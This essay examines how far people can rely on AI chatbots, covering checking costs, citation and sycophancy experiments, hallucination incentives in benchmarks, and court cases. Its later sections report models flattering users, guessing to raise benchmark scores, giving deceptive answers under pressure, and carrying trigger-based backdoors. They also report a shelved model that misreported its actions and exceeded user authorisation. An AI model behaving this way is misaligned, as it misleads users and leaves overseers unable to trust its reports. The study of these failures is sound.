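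The two models differ mainly on the normative expectation, since both require a predictive one. A user who can't feel betrayed by a chatbot can still get good directions from it. Pritchard makes the same point about people with the example of someone who relies on a slapdash tax adviser, without trusting him, because the adviser's boss regularly audits his work. So usefulness doesn't require trust in the full sense, but it may require reliance on answers that the user hasn't checked.

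### When is an answer worth checking?

Suppose that checking an answer costs £2, and that acting on a wrong answer costs £100 more than catching the mistake first. If the system is wrong a fraction *p* of the time, acting without checking costs an extra £100*p* on average, which is less than the cost of checking if *p* is below 2 per cent. If a mistake costs only £10 more, the limit rises to 20 per cent. In general, acting without checking makes sense when the error rate times the extra cost of an error is less than the cost of a check. The same calculation works for minutes or anything else the user cares about.

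The rule assumes that a check catches every mistake. A check that catches only half of them is worth half as much, which raises the first limit from 2 to 4 per cent. Poor checks are therefore a reason to check less often, though they may also be a reason not to use the system at all.

A person deciding whether to use an AI system at all also has to consider what she would do otherwise. Suppose a programmer could write a short program herself at a cost of 20, or test a chatbot's version at a cost of 2 and write her own only if it fails. A tenant could consult a lawyer at a cost of 20, or have the lawyer check a chatbot's answer at a cost of 19, because the lawyer would have to read the same lease and look up the same law. An uncaught mistake costs the programmer 100 and the tenant 1,000, plus the 20 for then writing the program or consulting the lawyer.

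| Average cost | Program, if the chatbot is wrong half the time | Legal advice, if the chatbot is wrong one time in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 20 | 20 |
| With the chatbot, checking every answer | 12 | 19.2 |
| With the chatbot, checking nothing | 60 | 10.2 |

The programmer would be foolish to believe her system, but she benefits from it, and it would save her something even if it failed almost nine times in ten. The tenant's system is far more accurate, but she saves almost nothing if she has every answer checked. Nearly all of its value to her comes from acting on its answers without checking them, which is cheaper than seeing the lawyer only if the error rate stays below about 2 per cent.

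A test finds only the mistakes it was written to catch, so a program that sorts ten names correctly may still fail on ten thousand or expose somebody's password. Some legal answers, on the other hand, are easy to check once found. If the tenant asks which clause of a long lease mentions pets, she can read that clause herself. Finding something often takes much longer than confirming it, which answers Magnus's question of why anyone who is going to consult other sources should bother with a chatbot.

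Medical advice can be worse than legal advice in this respect, because a patient who asks a chatbot whether a lump is harmless may learn the truth only when it is too late for treatment. She can still use the chatbot without believing what it says. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help people who consult a doctor or lawyer by explaining jargon and proposing questions to ask. If a proposed question is bad, the patient loses a minute of the appointment, but the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

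Many people, however, can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise have to guess. If a tenant's own guesses would be wrong 30 times in 100 and the chatbot's answers 10 times in 100, she does better by following the chatbot, even though its error rate is far above the limit for somebody with a lawyer. People who can't check an answer may have the most to gain from relying on it, but they will also take the longest to find out if it was wrong.

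### Is a low error rate enough?

Pritchard accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but argues that people should not trust it, even in the way they trust an object. He says that trust requires safety, meaning that the thing could not easily fail. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but is so badly designed that it nearly fails every time, and thinks nobody should trust it. He argues that a chatbot is similar because it usually gives true answers but is indifferent to the truth, so it could easily have given a false one. Since knowledge also requires safety, a person who believes something only on the basis of a chatbot's answer doesn't know it. Someone who checks the chatbot's answers can still gain knowledge.

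The parachute is a poor example, because a one in a hundred chance of death is reason enough to refuse it. A second parachute that opens 99 times in 100, and has a hidden tear the other time, would be no better for the person wearing it. Pritchard also asks readers to imagine that someone tears up their lottery ticket just because the odds were so long. But if the ticket had one chance in a million of winning £5 million, tearing it up cost £5 on average, and looking up the result would have taken a minute. Tearing it up is therefore a mistake under the checking rule, which doesn't depend on safety. Pritchard may well be right about what counts as knowledge, but a person deciding whether to act on an answer apparently needs to know only how likely it is to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be.

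Safety matters more when nobody knows that chance for the question at hand. A parachute that comes close to failing on every jump may fail more often in damp weather, and its record in dry weather won't reveal this. Pritchard notes that an AI system can describe one image accurately and fail badly on another that looks identical to people. According to Magnus, a chatbot's error rate varies with the topic, the wording of the question, and whatever its developers have changed since anyone last measured it. So even if a chatbot gets 99 per cent of some test right, the tenant doesn't know how often it is right about evictions in her town.

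She could hardly check the system's error rate by herself. A system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of answering 150 questions in a row correctly. She would therefore need to ask about 150 questions about evictions, know the answers to all of them, and see no mistakes before she could be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 2 per cent. She might then have to start again if the system was replaced by a new version.

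In practice, a chatbot's user has to take somebody else's word for how accurate it is. People who read a thermometer don't have to trust it as they would a speaker, but they do trust whoever calibrated it. On the instrument model, then, users have to trust the people who test the chatbot and publish the results, rather than the chatbot itself. Marchal and colleagues similarly observe that a human expert's credibility rests partly on institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They want the public to help decide how much error is unacceptable before AI systems act on their own in fields like medicine and law.

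### Advice that nobody can test

A reader who can't test a claim online can still look for signs that it is true. Magnus considers five familiar methods and finds that all of them work badly for chatbots:

- **Authority.** Readers prefer established sources, but Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, since it has a model of what people write and no separate model of the world.
- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.
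- **Plausibility.** Readers can reject an answer that is obviously wrong. ChatGPT once attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and the name alone shows that this can't be right. But a plausible answer may only be a plausible guess.
- **Calibration.** Readers can test a source on what they already know. ChatGPT could be quite good on a closely related topic and still get this thesis wrong.
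- **Sampling.** Readers can compare several sources, but Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one.

Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Newer research systems, as Marchal and colleagues describe them, compare several sources and recheck their reasoning when the sources conflict. That should make answers more accurate, and it weakens his objection that a chatbot has only its model of what people write. His point about style still holds, because fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

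*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a different kind of evidence for cases where nobody knows the right answer. It sorts recommendations by whether they have no support in the user's situation, support only if further details turn out a certain way, support throughout that situation, or support beyond it. Four tiers of tests on the model's behaviour determine each recommendation's category. A tenant could try an informal version of this if a chatbot advises her to withhold her rent. She can ask again and mention that her lease has a fixed term. If the advice changes, it depended on a detail she had left out.

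Such tests can expose fragile advice, which is roughly what worried Pritchard. But advice based on a widespread myth about tenancy law might stay the same however the details are changed, and it would then look well supported. The paper itself distinguishes between whether there is support for relying on a recommendation and whether the recommendation is correct.

Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that where the stakes are high, an AI system should answer yes or no only if it can supply grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". His example is a citizen who asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, but still ask why corruption counts as serious only at $500,000 or more. If the answer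 states this threshold, she can dispute it with the institution that set it.

Jülich applies this stricter standard to machines because journalists and experts can be held accountable for their claims through corrections, legal liability and loss of reputation, while there may be nobody to hold accountable for a machine's verdict. Under his proposal, people would not have to trust the system's verdict without checking it, at least if they had time to read the grounds. The proposal would also leave many questions undetermined, even for people who have to act soon, such as a tenant with a court hearing the next day.

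### What makes people believe a chatbot?

Citations are meant to let readers check an answer, but they can also persuade readers who don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in March 2024 with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants were shown citations to relevant web pages, while others were shown pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

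Ding and colleagues report that answers with citations received higher trust ratings, and that one citation raised ratings about as much as five. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The increase from random citations seems to have depended on participants not checking them. When participants had checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

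Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but they may have been suspicious already, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. Even the relevant pages weren't the source of the answers, because the experimenters found them by putting GPT-4's finished answers into a search engine.

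A chatbot's developer loses very little by giving an irrelevant citation if nine readers in ten never look at it, unlike the lamp seller who has to honor a money-back guarantee. Jülich reports a 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Longer explanations may not help either. Marchal and colleagues cite research showing that some users ignore complex explanations, while others rely on a system too much just because it offers one.

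These experiments show that a feature can raise trust without making the answer more likely to be true. Developers who want people to use their products have a reason to add such features, whether or not anyone checks them. The experiments don't show that people trusted chatbots too much overall, since Ding and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were true.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some aged 10 to 13 made chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and still called them trustworthy because a chatbot does what it was built to do. Older students connected trustworthiness with being open about limits and no more confident than the evidence allows. The younger ones were applying the instrument model rather strictly. Like the town where everyone says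 the opposite, a chatbot that is always wrong in the same way is informative, but only to users who know how it works.

### Can people use what they say they distrust?

*Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* (Boyd, April 2024) reported that more and more people were using chatbots, although a recent survey had found that ChatGPT's users overwhelmingly distrusted it on the coming US election. If people use a system heavily while saying they distrust it, perhaps its usefulness doesn't depend on their trust.

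This counts against the strong claim that people won't use a system unless they trust it. The programmer's case already showed that people can benefit from a system they don't trust. But people who distrust a chatbot about elections may not ask it about elections, and may still follow its recipe for soup. What people say in a survey about a whole topic is also a poor guide to how they will treat a particular answer from the chatbot. In an experiment that Ding and colleagues ran a month before Boyd's article appeared, participants trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. The researchers suspect that people phrased political questions to suit what they already believed.

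People may also judge advice differently when they don't know where it came from. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that lay people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they weren't told the source. In a separate experiment, lay people could tell the two kinds of advice apart, but this doesn't show that they prefer advice they know came from a machine. All of this evidence involves systems from 2024 or earlier, so people may trust current ones more or less than these results suggest.

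The weaker claim is that an AI system's usefulness depends on reliance when checking its answers is impossible or takes nearly as much work as doing without the system. Heavy use by people who report low trust doesn't refute this. A counterexample would need people to benefit from such answers without acting on them unchecked or having anyone else check them. A patient who takes a chatbot's questions to her doctor doesn't qualify, because the doctor does the checking. If participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment are typical, people who say they distrust chatbots may still be relying on them whenever they read an answer without checking it.

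### One system, millions of users

Suppose 1,000 visitors to different towns each ask a different stranger for directions to the station, and strangers are wrong 5 per cent of the time. About 50 of the visitors get lost. Now suppose all 1,000 are in the same town and ask the same chatbot, which is wrong about 5 per cent of towns. Usually nobody gets lost, but in one town in twenty all of them do. The average number of lost visitors is the same, but when the chatbot is wrong, they can't learn the right way from each other because they all got the same wrong directions.

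A second opinion is also worth less when it comes from a similar chatbot. If two strangers are each wrong one time in twenty, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in 400. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may both be wrong nearly one time in twenty, in which case their agreement adds almost no evidence. Marchal and colleagues worry that if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, those systems may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. AI systems could also publish material that looks like the work of many independent sources, creating a false impression of agreement.

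When an AI system's error is exposed, all its users have a reason to trust it less. A visitor who catches a stranger lying learns little about anyone else in the town. But when a court discovers that ChatGPT has invented legal decisions, every lawyer who uses the same system has a reason to look up its citations, including those who have received only real ones. Similarly, if one man ran every lamp stall in the country, he would lose customers everywhere after one exposed lie. Buyers would doubt his true statements too, and pass up good lamps.

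How much less users should trust a system after a mistake depends on what the mistake shows about its other answers. An invented court case suggests that other citations may be invented, but is weaker evidence that the system's arithmetic is wrong. Knowing when to trust the system again is also hard. As Magnus points out, when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its developers may have improved it generally or may have fixed only that answer.

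A single correction to a shared system can reach everyone who asks from then on, which gives the system a clear advantage over a thousand strangers. Even if nine users in ten never check anything, the tenth can protect the rest by reporting a mistake, if the company acts on the report. Marchal and colleagues propose public records of important updates and of false outputs that developers have retracted. Such records would also help users who had already acted on the earlier answer, as long as somebody told them.

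### Do people's own statements become harder to believe?

Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of published US news articles. If readers can't tell which ones, doubts about AI text may spread to text that people wrote.

The argument about style shows how this could happen. Suppose people who know physics write 80 of every 100 articles that sound like a physicist's work. People who know no physics then use chatbots to publish another 60 that sound just as good. Now only half of the 160 articles come from people who know the subject. The real physicists write as well as before, but a reader who can judge only by style should believe them less. A reader who recognises the author's name or trusts the journal loses nothing, so the damage should be greatest for honest, little-known writers.

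Doubt could also spread because people can't tell who is vouching for a statement. Sparrow and colleagues warn that the use of AI must not prevent people from attributing testimony to human beings. If a doctor uses a chatbot to draft a letter and reads it carefully before signing, the statement is still hers. If she signs it unread, she is vouching for things she may not know. Once her patient learns that she sometimes does this, he has a reason to doubt even the letters she wrote herself.

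Marchal and colleagues fear a "verification crisis" in which readers can no longer settle disputes by asking where a claim came from, because AI systems can produce convincing sources as easily as convincing claims. They suggest signed records of who made a piece of content and with what tools, and protected collections of human-vetted knowledge. Their fear is a forecast about future systems, not a measurement of what readers believe now. An experiment could test it by telling one of two groups how much AI text is in circulation, showing both groups the same human-written statements, and comparing how far each group believes them. The result might well differ between anonymous statements and those from people the readers know, since someone who has become wary of unsigned web pages may rely more on friends, or on strangers they can ask in person.

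## What holds AI systems to the truth?

Shame and the loss of their neighbours' respect can discourage people from giving a stranger false directions, but a chatbot probably feels no shame, and nobody can snub it. Its users can leave, and a court can make the company behind it pay damages, but these penalties change the chatbot's answers only if the company changes the chatbot. Its truthfulness therefore has to come mostly from training, which reinforces whatever is rewarded and sometimes rewards a false answer more than an honest "I don't know."

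### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace chatbots' confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, to how developers train and test the models. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Some of a model's errors begin in pretraining. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name indicates when he was born. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no fine-tuning should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

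Fine-tuning could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know." A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore gives it a higher average score than abstaining, even when its chance of being right is small.

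If each error loses 3 points, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 − (0.8 × 3), or −2.2, on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. A model that is 75 per cent sure breaks even, because 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) is 0. In general, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their formula gives 3, as does United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*.) Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the threshold, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

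They also examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth might score that answer below a fair one that contained a made-up fact.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The last two rows below show the models' average scores, calculated with and without a penalty.

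| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Average score, 3 points off per error | −2.01 | −0.56 |

The older model scores higher if only right answers count, although it is wrong almost three times as often. A penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would put the newer model ahead. With the 3-point penalty, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing. A user who gets a definite answer to one of these questions should be about 46 per cent confident in it if it comes from the newer model, and 24 per cent if it comes from the older one.

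*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, using a calculator for sums, and otherwise saying "I don't know." Such a system would refuse nearly everything people ask chatbots, so the practical question is how well a more useful system can tell which questions to refuse.

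There is some evidence that models can tell how likely their answers are to be right. Larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident.

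The arithmetic of guessing is hard to dispute, but it shows only what a model should do to get the highest score, not how much real models guess because of these tests. OpenAI accepts that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI's two models may also differ in many other ways. A better experiment would train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for errors, and compare the results on questions that neither version had seen.

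### Answers that people like to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. If people reward answers that tell them they are right, training will strengthen this tendency to agree, even when they are wrong.

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, on 2,000 true statements. Each model saw every statement from a user who claimed to know it was correct, from one who claimed to know it was incorrect, and from one who claimed not to know. OpenAI's o3-mini was more than 35 per cent more accurate when the user called the statement correct than when the user claimed not to know, and nearly 30 per cent less accurate when the user called it incorrect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases, so not all models simply follow the user.

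It can be reasonable to give some weight to a person who claims to know something. But a chatbot that agrees with everybody is as uninformative as a seller who says every lamp is in good condition.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by these users' ratings.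 In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback."

The users in that trial were not unusual. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these writers were, but the models on average told 51 per cent of them that they were not.

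Two experiments tested how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to be flattering or not. After the flattering conversations, participants rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than after the others, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the damage. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

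A stallholder's regular customers could catch him lying, but these participants had little chance of discovering that their adviser would have sided with almost anyone, so its flattery earned it undeserved trust. Reputation then gives developers a reason to make their products more flattering, since that wins more customers. However, Cheng and colleagues measured trust and intentions soon after the conversation. Some participants may later have apologised anyway, or trusted the chatbot less once the other person in the quarrel had answered back.

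Flattery also isn't always false. A test may have no way to mark an answer about whether somebody was right to leave a party early, which makes sycophancy harder to penalise than a wrong birthday. Persuasion raises a similar problem. Jülich cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### When a model rates its own answer as false

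A model may guess or flatter with no indication that its answer is false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model had such an indication and gave the answer anyway. They put three openly available models into scenarios with conflicting motives, for example in business or health care. Another AI system read each model's written reasoning and answer, and judged whether the model was trying to mislead someone. On one set of scenarios, it flagged between 11 and 57 per cent of answers as deceptive, depending on the model, although nobody had asked the models to say anything false. The scenarios were designed to create pressure, so these figures don't show how often the models deceive people in ordinary use.

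After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. Models often rated deceptive answers higher for defence than for truth. When people compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said in 78 per cent of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one rated higher for defence. A model loses nothing by giving a high rating, whereas a person who can't defend what she has asserted may lose her reputation.

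When a model rates its own answers as unlikely to be true, the low ratings can help catch deception. At best, comparing these ratings identified the deceptive answer in about 89% of pairs containing one deceptive and one honest answer, even when nobody had told the model to deceive. A human liar would probably not admit that her story was unlikely to be true if asked. But the method failed with some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Those models rated their false answers as likely to be true.

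Developers have found deception in much more capable systems. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

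False reports of this kind are a particular problem because people delegate work to avoid doing it themselves. A programmer who hears that all the tests passed may not run them again. If a grader sees only the report, a false claim that the job is finished earns the same reward as a true one. It isn't known whether this is what went wrong with Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the underlying model for later versions, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. That training will help only if the graders can tell when a report is false.

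### Honesty rules that developers write

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy and recommends that a model express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong.

Anthropic's constitution, in the version published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty for Claude than most people set for themselves. It asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements, so Claude should not make Judith's remark about her brother's cake or call the cake delicious. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude can still write fiction or play a part when a user asks.

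One of Anthropic's reasons for wanting Claude to be honest resembles the stallholder's. Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. But Anthropic also wants honesty to be part of Claude's character and not just a policy. If training can achieve this, Claude would stay honest even when nobody could detect a lie, roughly as Williams thought his hunters did because they valued sincerity for its own sake.

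Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when users rated the model well. Its decision to shelve Astra sixteen months later is some evidence that it meant this, although the model's tendency to exceed its authority might have been reason enough. The decision is weaker evidence that the rules work, since Astra deceived its testers even though OpenAI had such rules when it trained the model.

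If a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision, they can complain that the company broke its own published standard, whether or not it makes sense to blame the chatbot. But the company decides what to test and when to make exceptions, so it judges its own compliance.

### Should the standard be truth or belief?

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed truthfulness standards for AI that outsiders could enforce. They thought the penalties people face for lying would be hard to apply to AI. Laws and public disapproval often depend on whether a speaker meant to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine. Companies also lie less because their employees can be held personally liable, and an AI system can't be.

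They call a system honest if it says only what it believes, which is what sincerity means in people. They call it truthful if it says only what is true, whatever it believes. This standard is more demanding than truthfulness in a person, who needs only to be sincere and careful.

Evans and colleagues chose truth as the standard, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also saw a loophole in a standard of honesty, since training that rewards false statements and penalizes only insincere ones may produce a system that believes the useful falsehoods. A seller's chatbot might come to believe that every lamp is sound, and it would then pass any test of its honesty. The models that rated their own false answers as likely to be true show that something like this can happen, although researchers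 deliberately trained them to answer falsely.

Since no system can always be right, the proposed rule forbids only "negligent falsehoods," statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a chatbot sends a visitor to a closed station. If the station closed last year, the closure was widely reported and other systems had that information, the answer was negligent. If the station closed an hour ago, the answer probably wasn't negligent. The standard would rise as systems improved. One kind of institution would judge disputed statements, and another would certify systems as reliably truthful before and after their release.

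Somebody has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship or propaganda. They also worried that the institutions might make accepted opinion too hard to challenge. They suggested confining the rules to egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems put forward unconventional theories, and not tying the judges too closely to their earlier decisions. These limits would make the standard safer but weaker, because it would not cover the many misleading answers that are not egregious.

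Developers now routinely use some of the proposal's techniques, such as training on human judgements and retrieving facts from trusted sources. The proposed institutions have made less progress. No general body seems to judge or certify the truth of chatbots' statements, so there is little evidence about whether one would work. Companies' own rules still focus more on honesty than on truth. Such a body could perhaps start with AI systems' reports of their own actions. A log is enough to check whether a model ran the tests it reported running, and hardly anyone has a political interest in the result.

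### Can a certificate replace a speaker's good name?

Where the stakes are high, Jülich wants a machine's flat yes or no to have checkable grounds behind it, which would serve as a certificate for that one answer. His model is the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that mathematicians may assert only what they have proved by a construction. For example, nobody has shown whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of pi, so Brouwer would not even assert that it either does or doesn't.

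For public questions, this means that a denial needs its own grounds. If a chatbot finds no proof that a minister took bribes, it isn't entitled for that reason to say that she didn't. Jülich argues that a system that must give a properly certified yes or no in every case would need a method for settling every case. Without one, its designers must let it give some verdicts without grounds, treat a lack of proof as disproof, quietly exclude the hard cases, or allow it to answer "Undetermined."

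Jülich's standard is stricter than the penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, with a 75 per cent threshold, a chatbot that is 99 per cent sure should answer. For Jülich, even that much confidence isn't enough, because it gives a citizen nothing to examine or dispute. The lottery ticket holder had a similar objection to a claim that was almost certain to be true.

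Jülich accepts that the stakes must be high enough to justify the rule's drawbacks. But he makes a philosophical argument about design, which doesn't show that people would use the certificates. Readers in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom checked citations, so a certificate would probably protect most users only if auditors checked it. Jülich also leaves open who should answer for a bad verdict, since he holds that a certificate provides grounds but not someone who takes responsibility for them.

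### Who pays for a false answer?

Courts can assign responsibility without deciding whether a chatbot asserts anything. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the website, did not allow this. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

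In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of it was less accurate than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

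The ruling let Moffatt hold Air Canada to its chatbot's words, but awards of that size are a weak deterrent. If one misled customer in a hundred went to a tribunal and won 650 dollars, each false answer would cost the company 6.50 dollars on average. A company could easily save more than that by replacing its staff with a chatbot. Bad publicity may well have cost Air Canada more than the award did.

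A later American case had the opposite outcome. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The journalist didn't believe it and never published it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

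Although the two cases differ in many ways, including the kind of legal claim, together they suggest that what a company owes for a false statement depends partly on what people could reasonably expect from it. An airline's customers can expect its website to be right about its own fares. A developer that warns everybody not to rely on its chatbot lowers what they can reasonably expect, and may lower its liability too, even while it advertises the chatbot as a source of answers. Such warnings don't always protect the developer. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a provisional order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false claim its chatbot Grok made about a campaign group's funding.

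A lawsuit also requires a victim who notices the falsehood and can prove a loss. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (2024) that lawsuits miss much of the harm from what they call careless speech, which is answers that sound authoritative but contain small errors, leave out important context or hide uncertainty. One such answer may not hurt anyone enough for them to sue, but millions could gradually damage what a society knows. They find that duties to tell the truth in European law mostly cover particular professions, sectors and public bodies, and they propose one for companies that provide language models.

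A regulator could enforce a duty of this kind before anyone had lost money, without waiting for a customer like Moffatt to come forward. A warning at the bottom of the screen would also be a weaker defence. But the regulator would need a way to measure careless speech. Counting only right answers would reward guessing, as most benchmarks do.
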